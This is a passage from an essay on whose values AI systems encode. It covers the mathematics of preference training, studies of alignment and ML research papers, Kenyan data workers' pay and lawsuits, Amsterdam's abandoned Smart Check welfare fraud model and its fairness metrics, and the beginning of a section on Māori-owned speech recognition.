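new odds = old odds × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β)

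With equal starting odds and a penalty weight of 0.1, the chatbot favours A by over 4,700 to 1. The table gives the result for majorities of other sizes.

| Raters who prefer A | Score gap | Odds of A, penalty weight 1 | Odds of A, penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2.3 to 1 | 4,784 to 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 |

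At a penalty weight of 1, the chatbot would reproduce the split among the raters and give answer B three times in ten. At 0.1, it would almost never give the minority's answer. Engineers choose the weight to get fluent, high-scoring text, but their choice also determines how much of the raters' disagreement the chatbot reproduces. Real odds are usually less extreme, since engineers stop training before the optimum and a reward model that learns from many prompts at once seldom fits any single pair exactly. Some engineers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, using a method called direct preference optimization, which starts from the same formula and has the same optimum.

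Hiring more raters would not help the minority. If 70% of 13,000 people prefer A, the gap is still 0.85.

The choices also don't show how much each side cares. The seven raters who chose A may have found it slightly more pleasant, while the three who chose B may once have lost wages themselves, but the company records only the seven-to-three split. Some developers ask raters to mark how much better the preferred answer is, but that mark describes the answer's quality, not what is at stake for the rater. This ought to trouble a utilitarian as much as it does a critical theorist, because nobody can calculate total well-being from the number of people on each side.

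The formula also cannot distinguish a divided group from an uncertain one. A 70% share may mean that three in ten raters firmly believe a cheated worker should know her legal rights, or that every rater wavers and would choose B 30% of the time. The score gap is the same in both cases, so the engineers treat a settled minority opinion as noise.

### Ninety-four papers about human values

Alignment researchers often describe this work as teaching a model human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what those researchers mean by "values". Three of the six co-authors work at Google Research or Google DeepMind, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry.

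They started from four papers on preference training and its aims, each with more than a thousand citations. They then searched for papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four and sorted the 576 results by number of citations. They discarded papers that mention value alignment only in passing and kept 94. Two co-authors read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it, choosing each time between two answers and "not applicable".

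The questions cover whether a paper defines value, whether it recognizes one basic value or several, and whose values it refers to. They also cover whether values belong to individuals or groups, and whether the description of them is thin or thick, a distinction from anthropology. A thin description of fair pay might be a score from one to five, while a thick one would explain what people in a particular trade regard as a fair day's pay and why. The table shows the main results and how often the co-authors agreed with one another on each question.

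| What the papers do | Share of papers | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Treat values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Use preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Train or assess models by maximizing utility | 87% | 84% |
| Name no particular group whose values count | 91% | 80% |
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Describe values thinly | 66% | 53% |
| Treat values as unchanging | 53% | 51% |

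Only 9% of the papers base values on principles, and only 3% describe them thickly. Smart and colleagues revised their questions when they noticed how many papers used models in place of people, but they do not say what share of papers consulted anyone. The closest figure they give is that 29 of the 94 papers state how many raters took part, mostly fewer than a hundred. They also write that 77% of the papers with human raters omitted the number. These figures cannot both be right, because if 29 papers were the remaining 23%, about 126 papers would have used human raters, more than the total of 94.

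Smart and colleagues put the average agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen rates they list average about 70%. The annotators agreed only about half the time on the last two rows of the table, so those results deserve little weight. The sample also favours the main conclusion. Researchers who cite the founding papers of preference training are likely to work with preferences, and anyone who trains a reward model is maximizing something. A sample of papers about written rules for chatbots would have looked different. The choice of sample is less likely to explain why most of these papers name no group whose values count, since a researcher who trains on preferences can easily say whose they are.

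In a passage that Smart and colleagues quote from one of the four founding papers, the OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-3 to follow instructions admitted that they had aligned it to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own raters and researchers. Later researchers were often less careful. One team wrote that there was "no need to solve human values" before aligning a model that could do research.

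### What a preference leaves out

The habit of replacing values with preferences comes from economics, where the theory of revealed preference holds that people's choices show what they want. Smart and colleagues build on a 2024 critique by Zhi-Xuan and others, who call the approach "preferentist" and say it assumes that preferences represent values adequately, that rational people maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, and that a model aligned to preference data is therefore safe.

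The first assumption is the weakest. A rater who picks the friendly talk over the labour inspectorate may hold a considered view about conflict at work, or she may just like short answers or want to finish her shift. One paper in the sample optimized models for answers that were concise, humorous, philosophical, sycophantic or uplifting, and treated all of these as the same kind of preference. Smart and colleagues add that many preference data sets contain largely nonsensical conversations in which the rater picks the less absurd of two replies.

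A further difficulty for an emancipatory critic is that people adapt their wishes to what they can expect, which Waelen classes as constitutive power. Raters who have always worked where complaining is dangerous may sincerely prefer answers that steer users away from complaining. The chatbot would then pass on their caution to a user in a country with strong labour law, whose complaint would probably succeed.

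In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) states the problem without a theory of true interests. He borrows from economics the relation between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. An AI system can fail its principals because its objective is wrong or because they cannot see what it is doing. It can also do exactly what one group of principals wants, with their full knowledge, at everyone else's expense. A chatbot that talks workers out of complaints may be well aligned for the employer who licenses it, so calling a system "aligned" is incomplete without saying for whom. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a problem of governance, and that institutions must decide how the people affected can contest a system's objectives.

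The incomplete description already helps sell products. The European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives. Smart and colleagues say it chose them because the company claims its training method makes them value-aligned, and note that nobody had independently evaluated the method.

### Values in machine-learning research before chatbots

Abeba Birhane, one of Smart's co-authors, had led a similar study four years earlier, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022). Her team read 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They looked for what researchers praise in their own work, so a "value" here is a quality that makes research good. They analyzed more than 3,500 sentences by hand and found 59 such values.

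Performance appeared in 96 of the 100 papers, generalization (success on new data) in 89 and efficiency in 84. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Two-thirds did not mention any need in society, and 98 did not mention possible harm. Over the same decade, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55%.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that researchers define and apply the leading values in ways that generally centralize power. This argument depends on a close reading of how researchers used the terms, because the counts alone are not enough to support it. Efficient methods can also help a small university with few computers, and authors limited to eight pages may leave out concerns they have. But if performance means a score on a test that only a handful of companies can afford to top, a field that rewards performance will reward those companies.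 The growth in company authorship is consistent with this account, but it does not show whether company involvement led to the focus on these values or resulted from it. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the work to other parts of computer science and leaves the connection between values and funding for later study.

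The papers in this earlier study are now at least seven years old. Hardly anybody at those conferences wrote about values in 2019, but alignment researchers now do so constantly. Smart's results suggest that researchers' vocabulary has changed faster than their practice, because most of the newer papers still do not say whose values they mean.

### Kenyan data workers and what they earn

The raters hardly appear in this research. Much of what is known about them comes from journalists, courts and the workers themselves, and a good deal of it concerns Nairobi. The best-documented jobs there were labelling harmful material and moderating social media, which differ from ranking a chatbot's answers. But this work also sets values, because someone has to decide which sentences count as hateful before engineers can train a chatbot to avoid them.

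The report that drew most attention was Perrigo's TIME magazine investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023). Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, employed the workers, who read and labelled descriptions of child abuse, murder, torture and suicide. TIME explained that OpenAI wanted the labelled examples to train a tool to detect similar text and make ChatGPT less toxic. The lowest-paid workers earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, according to BigDATAwire. The EastAfrican's *More Kenyans take up dispute-riven tech jobs* puts the range at $1.46 to $3.74 and describes severe mental strain with little or no counselling.

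Facebook's moderators in Nairobi also worked for Sama. Some told the Associated Press that they watched horrific content for eight hours a day and earned 60,000 shillings ($414) a month (*Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*, ABC News). That is about $2.40 an hour for a forty-hour week. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes court papers in which moderators allege that colleagues in other countries earned $18 to $20 an hour for the same job. One of them said that the first video he reviewed included a massacre by the militant group Boko Haram, and that he carried on because he did not want to lose a job he had just started. Meta, Sama and a second contractor, Majorel, deny the claims and say that professionals looked after the moderators' mental health.

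The workers have also investigated their own industry through the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project spanning nine countries in which they choose the questions, interview their colleagues and decide how to publish the results. Michael Geoffrey Asia contributed an account of his own work. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Asia spent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame. He then worked a second shift impersonating AI sex chatbots for lonely customers who believed they were talking to a machine, while an algorithm told him which persona to adopt. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress.

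Kauna Malgwi, a former Facebook moderator, used European data protection law to ask Sama and Meta what data they held about her. Sama sent an incomplete file and did not mention that it had shared her data with Meta, according to an account that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. Facebook then also sent her data, which indicated that Sama had shared it. This matters because Meta says it did not employ the moderators.

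AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* describes workers "on the bench", whom a contractor suspends without pay but keeps on call. They cannot easily take another job while they wait, and the software that manages them may never call them back.

### Who has to answer to them

The legal cases have mostly been about who is responsible for these workers. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022. According to SOMO's *Kenya*, he argued that Meta used outsourcing to distance itself from its responsibilities. In 2023, 184 moderators also sued, saying that Sama had dismissed them for organizing a union and that Majorel had then blacklisted them, according to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023).

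In June 2023 a Kenyan labour court judge ruled that Facebook was the moderators' "true employer". In *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023), Foxglove, which supports the moderators' case, called the decision probably the first of its kind in the world. Progress after the ruling was slower than that headline suggested. That December another judge found that Meta had not deliberately defied an order to pay the moderators' wages. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that it could not be sued in Kenya. In February 2026 the labour court postponed its rulings in both cases, to the moderators' dismay. Two months later, according to an allAfrica report summarized by Ground News (2026), the court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators.

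Meta ended another contract. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported in April that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. Most of the 1,108 workers to be laid off trained AI systems, according to HapaKenya (2026). The Oversight Lab, a human rights group that monitors technology companies in Africa, counted nearly 2,000 affected workers since 2023.

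In August, thirty of the workers who had labelled data for Meta's AI sued both companies for 3.6 billion shillings. Citing their documents, Muthoni reports that the shift grew from seven hours to almost eight and a half while the break shrank from 46 minutes to 30. One worker says that when he protested about sexual videos that kept appearing on his screen, the company gave him a non-disclosure agreement to sign. Some of the material came from Meta's camera glasses. The workers also filed what appears to be a training manual, with instructions to give answers they would find helpful as human users. So at least some of them judged what makes a good answer, much as raters do in preference training. Under their exit forms, they could not discuss the work for five years.

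According to Outsource Accelerator, Sama says in its defence that the workers received living wages, full benefits, medical cover and counselling. The courts may find otherwise. But even if Sama is right, Meta could end the work of 1,108 people without having to justify the decision to any of them, because they formally worked for another company. This is domination in the sense of the landlord and tenant, and better pay would not change it. The 2023 ruling matters because an employer has to give reasons for a dismissal and can be made to defend them in court, while a client can let a contract lapse.

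Other reforms do not bind the client. Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford, scores outsourcing companies, including Sama, on their labour practices, in the hope that clients and investors will reward the better ones. This helps where a client cares about its reputation, but the client can still take its work elsewhere. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* describes a bill that would make it harder for contractors to avoid responsibility. Kenyan tech workers have challenged the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024 in court. According to Nderi (2025), in *Kenya*, they regard it as the product of lobbying by technology companies after the Meta lawsuits. Being able to sue a contractor helps workers, but if liability ends there, the company that sets the tasks and controls the money is not held responsible.

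Unions could reach further, and the workers have begun to form them. Mathenge's *Data Workers Organizing* documents how conditions at Sama led to the founding of the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. The Data Labelers Association, of which Asia is secretary general, campaigns for better pay and benefits, mental health services and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. A Kenyan court has ruled that outsourced workers in general may join unions and benefit from collective agreements (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*). Unlike the Norwegian metalworkers, these organizations most need to bargain with a company that is on another continent and says it is not the workers' employer. Techweez's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Oversight Lab was still calling for compensation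 and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

### Models in place of raters

Many developers would rather not hire raters. In the papers that Smart and colleagues read, researchers describe people as expensive, slow and unreliable about their own preferences. They let a language model choose between the two answers instead, and some get the feedback from simulated people. Smart and colleagues call this trend "alignment without humans".

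There is a good case for using models instead of people to sort horrific material. No one should have to read descriptions of child abuse all day so that a chatbot can avoid them, and if a model can do the sorting, fewer people will be harmed. But this benefits future workers. Those who already have post-traumatic stress still need treatment and compensation, and those who lose their jobs need an income. Such a model has also usually learned from earlier human labels, so the companies continue to profit from work they paid for at two dollars an hour.

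Whether the change also removes a way for people to contest a chatbot's values depends on how much raters could contest them before. They could do very little through the ratings themselves. They followed a manual, the training treated their disagreements as noise, and they could not discuss the work in public. A rater who thought the overtime user should hear about the labour inspectorate could choose answer B, but other raters could outvote them.

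Raters have had more influence as witnesses than through their ratings. The public knows what went into ChatGPT's filter because Kenyan workers talked to a reporter, and a judge in Nairobi has seen examples of the labelling tasks because thirty workers attached them to a lawsuit. Raters can also organize and refuse work. Replacing them with a model may reduce exploitation, but it removes the people most likely to object from inside the company and further concentrates control over the chatbot's values among the researchers who write the instructions.

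It would be more defensible to use models for the graphic material and keep human raters for contested questions, such as what to tell a worker whose employer is cheating her. The raters would need to be free to talk about the instructions, and someone would have to be obliged to respond. Smart and colleagues do not test whether models judge such questions differently from people, which would be worth checking before developers drop the human raters.

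### The case for preferences

Preferences can be measured, an advantage their critics tend to pass over. Engineers can set aside some of the raters' choices and check whether the reward model predicts them, so they can see when it fails. No comparable test exists for whether a chatbot's answers reflect what dignity means to dockworkers in Mombasa. Smart and colleagues recommend using anthropology to give more detailed accounts of what people value in particular settings, but they only outline these accounts and do not show how to train a model on one.

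If opinion changes, a company can also collect new choices and retrain the model, and those choices may reveal a change that no expert expected. Most important for an emancipatory approach, asking people what they prefer is less paternalistic than deciding for them. If a panel of ethicists overrules the seven raters in ten on the grounds that they have adapted to injustice, the panel is claiming to know other people's true interests, which is what critics attacked Marcuse for. The ethicists may be right about the overtime case, but the raters have no way to check whether they are.

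This is a strong defence of asking people, but a weaker defence of how companies ask them. The argument against paternalism depends on people speaking for themselves about matters that concern them, whereas a hired rater applies someone else's instructions to answers that strangers will receive. The preferences can be revised, but the company decides when to revise them and whom to ask. Engineers measure how well the reward model predicts the raters' judgments, which is no evidence that the raters resemble the users.

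Engineers could fix some of these problems while still relying on preferences. They could record which raters chose which answer, so that a consistent minority remains visible, and ask raters what their choices mean to them. When raters divide, they could train the chatbot to mention both the friendly talk and the inspectorate. Some researchers already fit separate scores for different kinds of user, arguing that people's preferences do not come from a single shared scale. Companies could also ask the public about the written rules. These changes would give a company's researchers better information, but the researchers would still decide what to do with it.

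The Kenyan workers' own demands, pursued through the Data Labelers Association, are more basic. The campaign is about pay, health, benefits and the freedom to speak, and Koebler does not list a say in what chatbots value among its aims. An approach that starts from the dominated has to respect those priorities, even if scholars find the question of values more interesting. Ending non-disclosure agreements, as the workers demand, would also help raters gain a say in chatbots' values, since a rater cannot publicly dispute an instruction she is forbidden to reveal.

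## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare fraud model

Unlike the companies that hired data workers in Nairobi, the City of Amsterdam consulted some of the people its AI system would affect, and it let journalists study the code. From 2019 to 2023, the city's welfare department worked on Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The department followed almost all the advice AI ethicists usually give, but was still unwilling to use the resulting system. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

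### The childcare benefits scandal and earlier checks

Dutch officials distrusted people on welfare long before they had algorithms. In 1984 Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, lost her benefits because a neighbour who worked for the welfare office had secretly recorded a male friend's visits. In theory the friend could have been giving her money that she had not reported. She went to court and won, but investigators kept wide powers, and some people call them "toothbrush counters". Until 2007 Amsterdam's policy was to visit every applicant at home.

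In the childcare benefits scandal, the national authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. The tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm to pick out possible fraudsters, which Amnesty International (2023) counts among the causes of the scandal.

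Cities had similar trouble. Rotterdam used a system that ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, and that picked out single mothers with migrant backgrounds, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Amsterdam had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, said officials wanted to use Smart Check to limit checks to the people who really needed them.

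### How the model selected people

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit her home unannounced, while the money she needs is delayed. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The welfare department hoped that its fraud model, Smart Check, would eventually replace the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people for investigation and flag them more accurately. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

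The engineers chose an explainable boosting machine, which essentially adds up a separate contribution from each fact about an applicant, so staff can see what raised her score. Smart Check used 15 facts, including her assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The engineers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. A score above 0.56 flagged an applicant for investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, one investigator would first check whether the flag made sense, a second would investigate, and a third official would decide on the benefit.

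The engineers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which came from the same process the city suspected of bias. The records also contained a much larger share of doubtful cases than the model would meet in use. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that staff had labelled more than half of the records "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged about 7% of the welfare population. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

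### Four measures of a fair search

Researchers usually test for group fairness by comparing a model's mistakes across groups. For Smart Check, a wrong flag was an application that the model selected but that a human expert then saw no need to investigate further. Lighthouse obtained the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and they look very different depending on the denominator used.

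| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags (statistical parity compares these) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the flags that are wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications that the model flags (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Flagged Dutch applicants were more likely than flagged non-Dutch applicants to have done nothing wrong. By the other measures, non-Dutch applicants fared worse, and those with sound applications were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants with sound applications.

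A group's false positive share equals the share of people flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong, which for non-Dutch applicants is 0.530 × 0.333, or 0.177. The figures also imply that experts found fault with about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones. If engineers made the model flag the same proportion of sound applications in both groups, wrong flags would make up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group, because a smaller share of its applications is sound. Either the share flagged or the share of flags that are wrong would then also have to differ between the groups. As long as experts find fault more often in one group than the other, no adjustment can make all these measures equal across the groups unless the model never flags a sound application.

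The city chose to equalize the false positive share because it reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that every group should bear that harm equally. This is a humane reason, but equal shares can still leave people with sound applications at unequal risk. If the city had brought both groups to 14%, a Dutch applicant with a sound application would have faced a risk of about 26% of being flagged, and a non-Dutch one about 35%. Every measure in the table except the share flagged also depends on the experts' judgment. If they find fault more readily with migrants, some of the model's wrong flags count as correct, and the test understates the bias.

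### The correction and the live pilot

The city first ran the model on recent applications without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured bias among its own caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

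To correct the model, the engineers changed how much each training record counted. Among the applications that had merited investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. Among the sound applications, they did the reverse. This made the facts typical of non-Western applicants look less suspicious in the training data. In the next test, the gap almost disappeared, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the engineers had corrected only for nationality. CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* reports that a researcher had already found, in a 2020 study at the city, that formulas meant to make algorithms fairer "don't always deliver on their promises".

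The live pilot ran for several months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was supposed to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that merited investigation. The bias also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others. Lighthouse suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for a population with so few doubtful cases. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction.

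The city's research platform, Open Research Amsterdam, reports instead that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account of the model's performance is more convincing because its figures come from tests that city officials ran on the real data, and because the pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, did not defend the model as a success. The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. If the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, women's risk would be about 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. In a pilot this size, the city could have real grounds for concern and still be unable to prove discrimination or rule it out.

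De Koning wanted perhaps another year of testing. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination, and the city council agreed the following April. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### What the Participation Council could do

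Dutch municipalities must involve welfare recipients in how they carry out the welfare law. Amsterdam did this through the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. Officials presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, said everyone was against it.

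After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project. It argued that processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the use of age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control. The engineers removed age and reduced the number of variables, and the city went ahead. The elected city council had no vote at this stage either. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

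The Participation Council could give advice, asked or unasked, but the city did not have to follow it. The council influenced the data that went into the model, but officials decided whether to have one. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion in that group". The members' distrust came from long experience of the welfare office, which is relevant evidence when deciding whether to give that office a new way to select people. The elderly campaigner predicted the outcome more accurately than the consultants and data protection officials who approved the project.

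The city did stop 20 months later, but for the narrower reason that Smart Check failed its bias test. If it had passed, the council's objections about privacy and proportion would not have prevented its use. Open Research Amsterdam nevertheless lists the project among its examples of citizen participation and praises the council's "valuable input".

In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. Its published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) does not mention Smart Check and gives as the only reason that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly. A successor started a year later under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). Its members get staff support and timely information, and the city's executive must expressly weigh their advice. But the executive appoints them, may ignore late advice and can decide against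 them. Former members of the Participation Council may not join. The city says this gives others a turn, but it also excludes people who remember how the last consultation went.

### Equal errors and an unequal burden

In its version of standard applied ethics, the city asked whether Smart Check's mistakes fell equally on different groups of applicants. This question is easily confused with the emancipatory one of why officials search poor people in particular, and whether those people may refuse.

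The answers can differ widely, as an invented city of 100,000 adults shows. In this city, 10,000 people apply for welfare and the other 90,000 claim tax deductions, which also cost the public money. A tenth of the people in every group make a serious error on their forms. The city's model screens only the welfare applicants, catches 80% of their errors and wrongly flags 10% of their sound applications.

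| Group | People | Serious errors | Errors caught | People investigated without cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch welfare applicants | 6,000 | 600 | 480 | 540 |
| Other welfare applicants | 4,000 | 400 | 320 | 360 |
| Residents who claim tax deductions | 90,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |

The model is fair to both groups of applicants by all four measures. In each group, it flags 17% of applicants and 10% of sound applications, 53% of its flags are wrong, and wrongly flagged applicants make up 9% of the group. Yet all 900 people investigated without cause are welfare applicants, while 9,000 residents with errors on their tax forms are not contacted.

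The example is exaggerated, since real tax offices check returns too. An ethicist using the standard method could also add a row for taxpayers and object to the result. The mathematics allows this, but someone has to think of it, and a team assigned to improve welfare screening has little reason to compare its applicants with people outside its department. The city tested for bias by nationality and gender within the group it had already decided to screen.

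The ordinary reason officials search the poor is that welfare depends on need, so they have to find out who needs it. That justifies asking about income and savings, but it is less clear that it justifies unannounced visits, or risk scores for everybody when few applications are fraudulent. Someone who needs the money for rent cannot realistically refuse a search. She can appeal if the city rejects her application, as Grumböck did, but she has little chance to contest her selection for investigation before the letter arrives. Smart Check might have helped a little, because staff could have told her which facts raised her score, whereas a caseworker may have only a hunch.

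### The city's reasons

The best argument for the model is that ending the pilot meant going back to caseworkers, a process the city knew to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, made this point, and Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. Van der Vliet said her group had always maintained that the old system was discriminatory. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to deal with the cost of living, the endless paperwork and officials' distrust.

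The city has acknowledged the problem but not solved it. In a letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that bias could not be ruled out because everyone has it. A second official reviews each decision on an application, and the department planned to supplement its suspicion-based checks with random ones to see whether bias played a part. This is a sound method because random checks find errors among people nobody suspected. The city had also promised a report on human bias, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. The letter mentions only four complaints since 2020 whose recorded subject included the word "discrimination". That is weak evidence that discrimination is rare, since applicants seldom know how officials treated others.

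Fraud control also has a public purpose. The Dutch government argues in its enforcement policy for 2026 to 2029 (Tweede Kamer, *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik op het gebied van belastingen, sociale zekerheid*, 2026) that acting against unlawful claims keeps social security affordable and preserves public support for it. If voters came to believe that many claimants cheat, they might cut benefits for everyone, and honest recipients would suffer most. The ministers report that benefit recipients also consider enforcement important, so an advocate who opposes all checks cannot claim to speak for every recipient. Early checks can also help applicants, because an error that officials find years later may leave a family with a large debt.

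These are good reasons to have checks, but they do not show that the city needed this model. Under its own policy, the government starts from trust and would rather officials sometimes treat abuse as a mistake than punish a mistake as abuse. Public confidence also suffers when an enforcement system accuses innocent people, as happened nationally in the childcare benefits scandal.

### When helping one group hurts another

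Full-time parents with sound applications were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse found that this gap widened after the reweighting to correct for nationality. The city missed this, and later said that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that fairness to migrants on average would not guarantee fairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Dividing applicants into smaller groups also leaves fewer cases in each, which makes bias harder to detect.

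Engineers could limit the harm to any group they know about, so that a correction for migrants could not raise the risk for parents beyond a certain level. This would at least make the trade-off visible, but somebody still has to choose the groups and the limit. Giving priority to the worst off is no simpler, because single parents could be the worst off in income and people without Dutch citizenship the worst off in legal security, and some applicants are both. The Dutch nationals whom the model wrongly flagged in the pilot were not a privileged group either, since they too were applying for welfare.

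Random selection would give everyone the same chance of a check, but many checks would find nothing. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, a hundred random checks will find about three. It is usually better to reduce the burden before dividing it. If officials investigate fewer people, ask for a missing document before they visit a home, and keep paying in the meantime, a wrong flag does less damage to both migrants and parents. Any remaining conflict should go to a body that includes both groups and can bind the department. Such a body could still outvote a small group, so that group's members would need a right of appeal.

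### The option not to build

De Zwart thought the city had applied every responsible-AI tool to a fundamentally bad idea. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Such a system would use much of the same data, and a mistake would usually mean an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation. A bill on proactive services would give Dutch municipalities more room to use personal data for this purpose.

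Amsterdam already has some tools that make life easier for claimants. One retrieves recipients' income data so they no longer have to send in a paper declaration, which often caused mistakes and stress, according to the Algorithm Register. Another, for self-employed people who need temporary help, treats the applicant's answers as true by default, compares them with other records and grants about 5% of applications without involving an official. These systems still give the city a great deal of information about poor people but, unlike with Smart Check, the city uses it to make claiming easier.

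Changing the rules sometimes achieves more than any software. Dutch welfare law now exempts gifts of up to €1,200, according to a government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. A recipient whose mother gives her a few hundred euros within that limit therefore does not break the rules. However, the government refused to exempt all gifts in kind, so officials can still look into gifts of groceries.

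Since the pilot, Bodaar has ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants in Amsterdam: "Niente, zero, nada." In a 2026 report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the computer scientist Hilde Weerts concluded that fairness methods cannot adequately demonstrate or prevent discrimination. They can measure a difference between groups but cannot show whether it is justified. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, she believes careful systems should be possible in some cases, though preventing fraud in the first place may be a better use of the money. Nearly thirty Dutch organizations have agreed on non-binding guidance for profiling algorithms.

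In June 2026, Amnesty International called on governments to ban risk profiling by law and to stop using it immediately until a ban is in place. Van Trigt (2026) reported the call in the Dutch news outlet Binnenlands Bestuur, noting that there is little evidence that such systems work. A ban would protect welfare recipients in a way the Participation Council could not, because a city could no longer overrule their objection to such a model. But caseworkers could still rely on hunches, and investigators would still have the right to visit recipients.

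## Māori speech recognition owned by the community that uses it

Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise the city about Smart Check but not stop it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is in a stronger position because it builds its own systems. The broadcaster, which belongs collectively to five local tribes, has developed speech recognition for te reo Māori, the language of the country's Indigenous people.

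Te reo has few speakers because the state suppressed it. From 1867 the law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and teachers shamed or beat pupils who spoke te reo. As families later moved to the cities, the share of Māori who spoke it fell from 90% to 12% within a generation, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). After long protests, the government made te reo an official language in 1987 and in 1990 began funding tribal radio stations, including Te Hiku.

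### From radio interviews to a speech model

Te Hiku's archive contains decades of interviews with elders, some of whom grew up with hardly any English at home. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, wanted learners to be able to listen to the interviews online and read along. Few people knew te reo well enough to transcribe them, and software could do so only after learning from recordings that people had already transcribed.

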